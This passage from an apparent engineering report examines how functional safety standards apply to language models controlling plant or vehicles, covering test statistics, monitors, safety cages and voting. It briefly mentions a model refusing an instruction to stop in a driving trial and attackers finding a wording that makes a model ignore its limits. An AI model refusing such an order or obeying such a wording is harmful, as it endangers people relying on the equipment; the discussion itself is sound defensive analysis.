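Designers can still write a partial specification, which rules out certain responses without identifying the right one. A rule that the temperature must stay between 20 and 85 °C would block the order for −15 °C, but it would accept both 36 and 40 °C, one of which is wrong.

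### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

AI developers use the term "value alignment" for the broader aim of making a system do what people want in cases that no rule covers. The term has entered car safety through ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles whose full title is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, quote its definition, which requires the system's behaviour to match both human values and "the expected human intent of the system". They also list its five measures and explain how each might apply to a language model:

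| Measure | Type | Possible use with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Qualitative | Try to provoke harmful behaviour, both in the general model and in the vehicle |
| Ethical framework | Qualitative | Argue that the complete system is ethically acceptable |
| Value specification | Qualitative | Describe the desired behaviour in a system prompt |
| Reward modelling | Quantitative | Train the model further on people's or another AI's judgements of its answers |
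| Robustness testing | Quantitative | Evaluate the model on a well-defined task |

A car maker that buys a model from another company can do most of this itself, except for reward modelling, which changes the model's parameters. Feakins and colleagues describe reward modelling as expensive and generally a matter for the supplier. A system prompt is cheap but relies on the model to follow it, which they report has been compared to "a fox guarding the henhouse". They add that the method can't be considered tested for safety-critical use until someone has tried it in context.

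The definition also joins two conditions that can conflict. If an operator orders the model to silence an alarm so that a batch can finish, obeying serves the operator's intent but may go against the values of people downwind. Refusing an order can also be dangerous, as when one model in a voice-driving trial by Feakins and colleagues refused an instruction to stop. The definition doesn't rank the two conditions, so the developer has to decide which one prevails for each hazard.

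Researchers outside the car industry don't agree on a definition either. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews 172 articles and describes value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI. That may suit a model whose users' wishes change, but an assessor needs a property that someone can check before the car goes on sale.

ISO offers little help with this. Feakins and colleagues count only a few short sections on value alignment in the roughly 170-page document, and none of its clause or annex headings mentions the subject. ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements are not possible because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Developers have to build an argument for each project instead. The five measures are a reasonable place to start that argument, but developers cannot use them to determine when a model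 is aligned well enough to control a car.

### Which harms from bad advice are in scope

Some harms are outside functional safety however well anyone specifies the model. Harm in IEC 61508 is limited to physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment, and it must come from some equipment under control. Bad advice can meet either condition without the other:

| Advice from a model | Result | Harm as defined? | Equipment under control? |
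|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reactor's high-pressure alarm | An explosion injures workers | Yes | Yes |
| Add twice the usual amount of thickener | A ruined batch | Arguably, as damage to property | Yes |
| Mix two household cleaners | Toxic gas in a kitchen | Yes | No |
| A distressed user's delusions are true | The user's mental illness worsens | Probably, as damage to health | No |
| Put your savings into one company | Financial loss | No | No |
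| Reject this job applicant, for a biased reason | Unfair treatment | No | No |

The thickener is a borderline case. TR 5469 describes functional safety as concerned with people and the environment and, "in some cases", with damage to products or equipment, so the company partly decides whether a spoilt batch counts. Mental illness is also borderline. In the definition, "physical" modifies only "injury", so damage to health can reasonably include mental health, although the methods were developed around physical accidents such as explosions and crushed fingers.

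The household cleaners example is more awkward. Poisoning is plainly harm, and a more careful model might have prevented it. But there is no machine to shut down, no safe state, and no demand rate from which to calculate an integrity level. Counting the phone that displays the advice as "equipment" would not help, because switching it off would not remove the gas.

Functional safety does cover advice given inside a plant when the safety argument relies on the person who receives it. But TR 5469 has no method for AI that provides the information, as opposed to AI in a protective device. A certificate for the reactor's functional safety would therefore be weak evidence that a model gives operators good advice, and no evidence about its advice to the public.

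### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between components that each do what their designers specified. On this view, reliability and safety are different properties, and making every component more reliable may not prevent such accidents.

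One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it followed those instructions. But catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. Because the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air. The software, the alarm and the valve all worked as specified.

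Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, STPA, analysts take each command in the system and look for situations in which it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. For the English reactor, they would ask when it is dangerous not to increase the cooling water. One obvious answer is during the minutes after adding catalyst.

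The usual reply is that integrity levels were never meant to cover everything. The IEC defines functional safety as only a part of overall safety. Analysts first identify hazardous events through hazard analysis, and integrity levels then apply to the safety functions for those events. Engineers can use STPA for that analysis and still give the resulting functions a SIL. The car standards allow for this. ISO lists Leveson's book and her STPA handbook in the bibliography of ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex with an STPA example.

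A trip responds to the dangerous condition itself, so nobody has to foresee the cause. An independent trip that stopped the reaction at high temperature could have prevented the release in England, even if nobody had imagined low gearbox oil and fresh catalyst on the same day.

The reply is correct about scope, but it doesn't answer most of Leveson's point. The relief valve in England also responded to the dangerous condition, and it released the chemicals by operating correctly. A SIL for that valve would have measured how dependably it opened. In the mixing tank example, the operator may mean Celsius while the model calculates in Fahrenheit, and the controller may then hold the tank perfectly at the wrong temperature, 36 °C. A higher SIL for the controller would only make it hold that temperature more dependably.

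## What testing can show about a conversational model's reliability

Once the engineers at the mixing tank have written down which temperature scale applies and which orders the model must refuse, they can send it test orders and count the mistakes. If it makes none, a short calculation gives a failure probability, but that calculation depends on assumptions that often don't hold for conversational models.

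### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on one order. If the tests are independent, the model gets *n* orders right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need a run so long that a model as bad as *p* would complete it at most one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

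For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number of tests needed is roughly 3/*p*. The table also shows the time needed if each test takes ten seconds and a person takes two minutes to check the answer.

| Failure probability to support | Tests without a failure | Running time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| 0.01 | 299 | 50 minutes | 10 hours |
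| 0.001 | 2,995 | 8 hours | 100 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 83 hours | 1,000 hours |

These four probabilities are the upper limits of SIL 1 to SIL 4 in low-demand use. Showing that the reactor trip meets its target of 0.002 takes 1,497 tests without a failure, or about 2,370 tests if the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure.

OpenAI's models got one or two of fifty orders wrong in tests of the text interface for machines. Even if those orders were a fair sample, one error in fifty is compatible with a true failure probability of up to 9 percent, and two errors with up to 12 percent. Only the 9 percent figure is below the SIL 1 limit, and only slightly.

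For a function that works continuously, testers count hours instead. A system with λ dangerous failures an hour survives *T* hours with probability e^(−λ*T*), so the same confidence takes about 3/λ hours:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without a failure | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 |

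Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from such figures that nobody can measure life-critical reliability by testing. They also rejected two ways around the problem. Extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers repair faults still takes too much testing. Combining separately written programs helps only to the extent that they fail independently, and demonstrating that independence is just as hard.

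Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, the chance that it survives another thousand is only about one half. Other evidence, such as good development practice, raises the reliability an assessor can justify claiming, but in their view not by enough for the most critical systems.

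Neither result rules out testing for modest reliability targets. A plant could run 299 orders in under an hour and check them in a day or two. At SIL 1 or the lenient end of SIL 2, it is harder to ensure that each test provides valid evidence than to complete enough tests.

### Whose orders the tests should resemble

The arithmetic applies to the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the component meets in real use. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of order *x*, and *O*(*x*) is 1 when the model fails dangerously on that order and 0 otherwise, then

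probability of failure on demand = Σ *P*(*x*) × *O*(*x*).

A model can therefore have different failure probabilities in two plants even when the software is identical. Zhao (2026) builds on this point in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a position paper with no new experiments. Zhao compares how an assessor would estimate the reliability of a coin, a conventional safety program, an image classifier, a driverless car and a language model service. The comparison covers ten points, including the unit of exposure, who judges failure and how long the claim holds. Zhao uses it to propose six lines of research.

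A model's failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. In results that Zhao cites from another source, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, the model would fail on about 13 percent of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41 percent.

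Zhao's worked example is a customer-support model that answers billing questions but cannot change accounts. The owner will accept it only if testers are 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations contain a serious failure. The testers estimate a rate of 1.8 percent, with an upper bound of 2.9 percent, so the owner should not accept the model, although its true rate may well be low enough. The figures are invented, and Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the proposed framework as a whole.

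Benchmarks seldom supply this kind of evidence, because their designers often choose hard questions to expose weaknesses. Zhao distinguishes such fault-finding from acceptance testing, which samples orders as users would send them. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

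In a plant, however, the dangerous orders may be rare. If one order in a thousand comes during an upset, a representative sample of 2,995 contains about three such orders, which provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves in upsets. Testers can include more of these orders and then reweight the results, but only if they know how often upsets happen and what operators type during them.

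### Related prompts and sampled answers

Suppose testers write 30 orders in ten wordings each, and the model passes all 300 tests. If the ten wordings of an order always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results. Those results can support a failure probability of 0.1 rather than 0.01.

Different wordings don't always succeed or fail together, either. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open-weight model, by up to 76 percentage points. Testing one standard wording can therefore miss most of the risk. The effective number of independent results is somewhere between 30 and 300, and testers have to estimate it from how similar the outcomes are within each order.

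Random word selection complicates the count further. Sending the same order ten times shows how much the answers vary, but not how the model handles other orders. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

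Tests must use the same sampling settings as operation. A plant that tests with random selection off and then operates with it on has tested a different system. Random selection does not by itself prevent statistical testing, because one fresh answer to each of many independently drawn orders still gives a valid estimate of reliability.

### Judging whether an answer is right

Testers also need a reliable judge of correctness. If the judge misses 20 percent of failures at random, supporting a failure probability of 0.01 takes 373 tests with no detected failures instead of 299. If it wrongly rejects 1 percent of good answers, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 2,995 tests, and someone has to examine each one.

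Mistakes that the model and its judge share are worse, because running more tests won't catch them. If engineers use a second language model as the judge, and both models calculate a 20 percent temperature decrease in Fahrenheit when the plant uses Celsius, the judge will approve every such error. Agreement between several judges doesn't reveal a bias they share, as Zhao points out, so people have to check some of the answers against evidence from outside the models.

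People also miss errors in a model's answers. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions answered correctly more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly while its remaining errors become harder to count.

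### Silent updates and hostile users

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. For a hosted service, that configuration includes the trained parameters, system prompt, sampling settings, filters, and any rules that route requests to different models. According to Zhao, Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only a few months apart. The plant can rerun its recorded orders if the supplier announces a change, but after an unannounced change it may continue to rely on evidence about a model it no longer uses.

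Engineers could send the same 299 orders every night to catch silent changes. This would probably reveal a rise in the failure probability to 1 percent. But if the probability had risen tenfold from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent, the nightly run would have only a 26 percent chance of producing any failures.

Failure rates measured on the operational profile do not apply to hostile users. If one wording in a million makes the model ignore its limits, ordinary operators may never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the relevant failure probability is close to 1. Zhao leaves this problem to a separate security argument, and IEC 61508 largely does the same. According to IEC (2026), the standard's third edition covers malevolent action only in the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to security standards.

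### Starting with partial confidence

Testing is rarely the only evidence of reliability. Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with a prior opinion, stated as a probability for each possible failure rate, but nobody can justify a complete set of these probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor commits to only one or two statements about the prior and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011) developed this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

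Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a program's failure probability is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit *b*. The worst case puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the rest just above *b*, where a bad program has the best chance of passing. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the limit is at least

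θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

For the reactor trip, let *b* be 0.002 and ε be 0.0002. The number of clean tests needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior belief that the failure probability is at most 0.0002 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 415 |
| 50 percent | 1,634 |
| 10 percent | 2,854 |

The standard calculation gave 1,497 tests. Good prior evidence can make most of them unnecessary, but a sceptical assessor needs more.

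A short trip program built from certified blocks might justify the first row. It is hard to see what would justify it for a hosted conversational model, since a benchmark score of 95 or 98 percent gives no reason to believe a figure of 0.0002. The method remains valid for such a model, but it does little to reduce the amount of testing required.

Knowing that a new model is better than the previous version is not enough to justify carrying over the old model's test record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that using beliefs about the old program as the prior for the new one can produce predictions that are too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new program is more reliable.

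### Whether AI needs its own SIL

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that AI needs no separate scale of safety integrity levels (SILs). Hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required SIL depends on the danger, whatever technology is inside. They suggest that an assistance system that a person can always override normally needs no SIL, but a robot that gives patients medicine needs one.

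A learned model makes some errors even when it works as built. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose counting its error rate toward the allowed rate of random failures, instead of relying on the development process to make such errors negligible.

Their example sorts objects into "left" and "right" from one measurement, which follows a bell-shaped normal distribution in each group. If the dividing line is three standard deviations from both averages, each kind of mistake has a probability of 0.00135. If a learned classifier with that error rate replaced the controller in the reactor trip, adding 0.0004 for the transmitter and 0.0015 for the valve would bring the total to 0.00325, above the allowed 0.002.

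The figure of 0.00135 assumes a normal distribution. Without that assumption, up to 10 percent of a group can lie more than three standard deviations to one side of its average. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assumed they knew the true distribution. They also show four data sets, constructed by the statistician Francis Anscombe, whose summary statistics agree to two decimal places although a straight line fits only one of them well.

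Counting errors against the budget is better than leaving them out, but it does not make them random failures. If a new sensor reads slightly high, every copy of the classifier may start making the same mistake on the same day. Braband and Schäbe therefore make checking the model itself the main part of the assessment and require that the model be disclosed to the assessor. A plant that rents a conversational model usually can't disclose it.

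### Proven in use

A company can also offer a long record of operation as evidence of reliability. Braband and Schäbe put the minimum at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and report that such records are hard to accumulate in practice. Their SIL 1 figure is based on the strict end of that level's failure-rate band, but their SIL 4 figure is based on the lenient end. Using the strict end for SIL 4 would raise its minimum to 3 billion hours.

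Even a long record can be weak evidence. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) describes reviewing a claim for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company wanted to use software in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years on one machine is 438,000 hours, which supports a failure rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, within SIL 1. But for software that acts only on demand, the relevant measure is the number of demands, not hours. If a shutdown program had passed all 20 real demands it faced in that time, the record would support a failure probability no lower than 0.14 per demand, which falls short of SIL 1.

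The forthcoming third edition of IEC 61508-7 revises Annex D, which covers proven in use, with what IEC describes as new wording, explanations and examples. In Part 3, IEC adds the requirements of a 2016 technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, to the main text and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Developers will have a fuller account of what a proven-in-use claim requires, but they will still need relevant, failure-free experience to make one.

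Specialists still disagree about the statistics. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list post by Ladkin, reports near-universal agreement that Annex D is not enough but much disagreement about what to add. Alexeev (2025), of the consultancy Gofore, says the amount of testing needed for non-deterministic algorithms is still "quite open".

A popular conversational model can accumulate hours of use much faster than reactor software. But most of those hours come from people writing emails or code, and hardly any from operators heating a tank. The supplier also has no complete count of failures, because users often don't notice or report wrong answers.

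### What 271 million driverless miles can establish

Waymo's taxis have one of the largest field records of any learned system in safety-critical use, and crashes are easier to count than a conversational model's wrong answers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes.

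An independent study also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

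There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often, on average, than human drivers in the places where they drove. An integrity level, however, is a claim about the rate of dangerous failures per hour. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 10.8 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would support a rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which falls in SIL 2. Waymo also changed its software during that time, so the miles do not all come from one system.

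Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo has only just driven about that far, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

An average also provides little information about a particular hazard. If Waymo's cars passed a closed freeway lane once every 100,000 miles, their whole record would include about 2,700 such encounters. The cars repeatedly drove into construction zones in 2026 while Waymo's overall crash figures remained excellent.

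### Task length and integrity targets

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

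Even SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands. At its 50 percent time horizon, a model fails five times as often as that, and at the 80 percent horizon, which METR also reports, it fails twice as often. These failure rates don't apply to a plant's orders, because setting a temperature is much easier than 27 hours of programming. The same model might set the temperature correctly 999 times in a thousand, but the time horizon isn't evidence about that figure.

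METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect model would fail 1 percent of the tasks, which is the most a 99 percent horizon allows.

Results on real work can differ greatly from benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's results to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026. Naam's estimates from real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction rather than a METR measurement, but a gap that large is a good reason to test on the plant's own orders.

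Results also vary between jobs within one company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's data on its own agents, published in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents passed 79 percent of the checks on training runs, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

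### What faster improvement can change

These failure rates may soon be out of date. If a model's failure probability on a fixed job halved every 3.6 months, in step with METR's doubling time, it would fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent in about two years. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to the measured ones, which gives some support to this possibility.

METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But failures on short tasks need not fall at a steady rate as horizons lengthen. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228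 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Better models may well close much of the gap in actual performance. They can also make testing cheaper by drafting orders and screening answers, as long as people check for mistakes the models share. A plant could have useful evidence within days if it tests a fixed version against a modest target, such as one failure in a hundred orders.

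Improving a model doesn't reduce the number of tests required, because that number depends on the target failure probability, not the model's true reliability. Without prior evidence in its favour, even a perfect model needs 29,956 tests without a failure to support a failure probability of 0.0001. Better average performance also can't protect the plant from an attacker who needs only one wording that works, or supply the missing specification for orders that nobody anticipated.

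Rapid improvement makes field evidence harder to collect. A plant that sends 20 orders a day needs 75 days to observe the 1,497 clean orders required for a target of 0.002. If the supplier replaces the model every 90 days, the plant has a complete record for only the last 15 days of each model's use.

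## Monitors, backups and limits around an unreliable component

When nobody can establish a model's failure rate, engineers can design the plant so that its safety doesn't depend on that rate. They place a simpler device between the model and the equipment, and develop that device to the integrity level the safety function needs. The model then needs no safety assurance of its own, provided it cannot disable the device or feed it false information.

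Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for relying on machine-learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can assure by conventional methods. They reason that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, and that nobody has that understanding of machine-learned components. The alternative, which they call the "trustworthy" perspective, is trying to assure the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

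The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 also favors an architecture that tolerates failures over only improving the AI. It describes several patterns, which designers can combine.

### A backup controller and a switch

In the Simplex pattern, a learned controller runs the equipment until a runtime monitor detects trouble, and a switch then hands control to a backup built without AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists the same four parts, describing the learned controller as high-performance and the backup as a verified safe controller. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 publication by Sha and cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

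The backup can be much worse at the job than the learned controller. In the mixing tank, it might just hold the temperature at 50 °C, or cut the power. Safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup all working. The monitor must also detect the problem while the plant is still in a condition from which the backup can recover.

The pattern suits hosted models because the monitor does not need access to their internals. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes an extension, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose internals are unavailable. *ADMITBench* also uses the same separation to test industrial advice. A language model proposes an action, and an independent program decides whether it is admissible and records the first check the action fails.

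Monitors can check a model's inputs, internal signals or outputs. Input checks are meant to detect situations unlike the training data, but simple limits on each reading do this poorly because they miss unusual combinations of normal readings. For example, the training data may include tanks at 80 °C and almost empty tanks, but none that were both. Internal measures of confidence are also unreliable, because learned classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Output checks can catch a dangerous command whatever caused it.

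TR 5469 allows the monitor to use machine learning too. One of its examples is a small network trained on the main network's outputs and labelled data to predict when those outputs are reliable. Developers then have to justify the monitor's independence, which is hard because the small network learns partly from the main network's mistakes.

### Confining outputs to a safe range

A supervisor can also leave the model in control but limit what it may command. The tank's text interface might be allowed to set any temperature from 20 to 85 °C, while an ordinary program rejects everything else. TR 5469 mentions "safety cage" as a name for this arrangement. The plant's safety then depends on the limits, the program that enforces them and, if the limits vary with conditions, the readings that set them.

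Rejecting an order is usually safer than adjusting it. If the model outputs an order for 500 °C and a program silently lowers it to the 85 °C limit, a nonsensical order produces the hottest permitted batch.

Fixed limits fail when commands that are safe individually become dangerous in sequence. A model that switches the target temperature between 20 and 85 °C every few minutes stays within its allowed range, but the repeated heating and cooling could crack a glass-lined vessel. Fixed limits also fail when the safe range depends on the state of the plant, or when the equipment takes time to respond.

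### Barrier functions for equipment that cannot stop at once

A warehouse cart cannot stop the moment its supervisor applies the brakes, so a rule that only forbids touching an obstacle acts too late. Engineers can instead use a barrier function, a formula that stays at or above zero as long as an accident is still avoidable. Let *d* be the distance to a fixed obstacle, *v* the cart's speed and *a* the deceleration its brakes can achieve. The cart needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so a suitable function is

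*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

While *h* is positive, the supervisor does not restrict the learned controller. When *h* reaches zero, the supervisor brakes fully. The remaining distance and the stopping distance then both shrink at rate *v*, so *h* stays at zero and the cart stops just short of the obstacle.

A cart moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking adds 0.2 metres. If a person is walking towards the cart at 1.5 m/s, the supervisor must add 1.65 metres for the 1.1 seconds until the cart stops, for a total of 2.85 metres.

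The guarantee depends on accurate sensors and an accurate description of the equipment in the formula. On a wet floor where the brakes achieve only 1 m/s², the cart needs 2 metres to stop from the same speed instead of 1, so a supervisor that assumes dry-floor braking will act too late. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, the guarantee also holds only for a limited worst-case control input, and the resulting safe regions are conservative because the method does not actively steer equipment back towards safer conditions. Designers can therefore use the barrier as the signal to switch to a conventional controller that does steer it back.

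### What an imperfect monitor adds

Suppose that a model gives a wrong command once in 100 and that a monitor misses one error in 100. Of 10,000 commands, 100 are wrong and the monitor misses one of them, so one command in 10,000 gets through. In general,

rate of undetected errors = *p* × *m*,

where *p* is the model's error rate and *m* is the fraction of *the model's own errors* that the monitor misses.

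Engineers often measure *m* on invented errors, such as an order for 5,000 °C. The model's real errors may be subtler. If the monitor misses 20 percent of them, 20 of the 100 wrong commands get through, which is one command in 500. The system's error rate is then twenty times what the engineers calculated.

Common-cause failure can produce such a figure. Suppose the model's instructions and the monitor's rules both come from a data sheet that gives the wrong temperature limit for one ingredient, and this mistake causes 19 of the model's 100 errors. The monitor misses all 19 and about one of the other 81, for a total of 20. A monitor that caught all of the other 81 would still miss the 19, and so would a second monitor programmed from the same data sheet.

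Engineers can measure *m* by testing, but this takes about as many commands as testing the whole system directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses at most one real error in 100, they need 299 real errors, all of them caught. If the model errs once in 100 commands, that takes about 29,900 commands. Testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 takes 29,956 commands at the same confidence.

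A very simple monitor can avoid this difficulty because it may have no relevant faults at all. Suppose that a model gets one command in 100 wrong, and that engineers have reviewed a ten-line monitoring program and its rules so thoroughly that they put the chance of any relevant fault at 1 percent. Even if a faulty monitor missed every one of the model's errors, the chance that the next command is wrong and gets through would be at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. This calculation requires only that the model's error rate is the same whether or not the monitor has a fault, so the two may fail on the same commands. The result expresses the engineers' uncertainty rather than a long-run rate, since a plant with a faulty monitor could let through one wrong command in every 100 until someone noticed. A language model cannot serve as this kind of monitor, because nobody could credibly claim a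 99 percent chance that it never makes a relevant mistake.

### Redundancy and voting

Designers can also run several components side by side and act on the majority's answer. If three models each err independently once in 100 commands, at least two err together with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 3,400 commands. The voter must work, and the models must fail independently.

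Identical copies of a program have the same software faults, so they do not fail independently. *GURU* reports that these shared faults are the main common-cause concern with digital control in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use different designs. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware.

Separately designed programs tend to fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, running them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were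 independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still cut failures by a factor of about three. An average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while an average group of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently at the average rate, a group of three would have outvoted the right answer on fewer than one input in a million, which would have cut failures by a factor of more than 800.

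There is less direct evidence about language models that answer live orders, but the available evidence supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. They may therefore be less able to catch each other's remaining mistakes.

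*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Those figures measure the size of forecasting errors, so an engineer cannot transfer them directly to failures on plant commands. But even a modest correlation does a lot of damage. If two components each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

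*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, this is about 0.0021, or one in 480, instead of one in 10,000.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

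Letting any model veto an action works better here than taking a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a system that acted only when all of them agreed would have acted wrongly on at most 1.6 percent. It would have stopped at every disagreement, which is acceptable only if stopping is safe and the plant can tolerate the interruptions. The 1.6 percent is still far above the 0.01 percent expected from multiplying the error rates of just two good models, as if their errors were independent.

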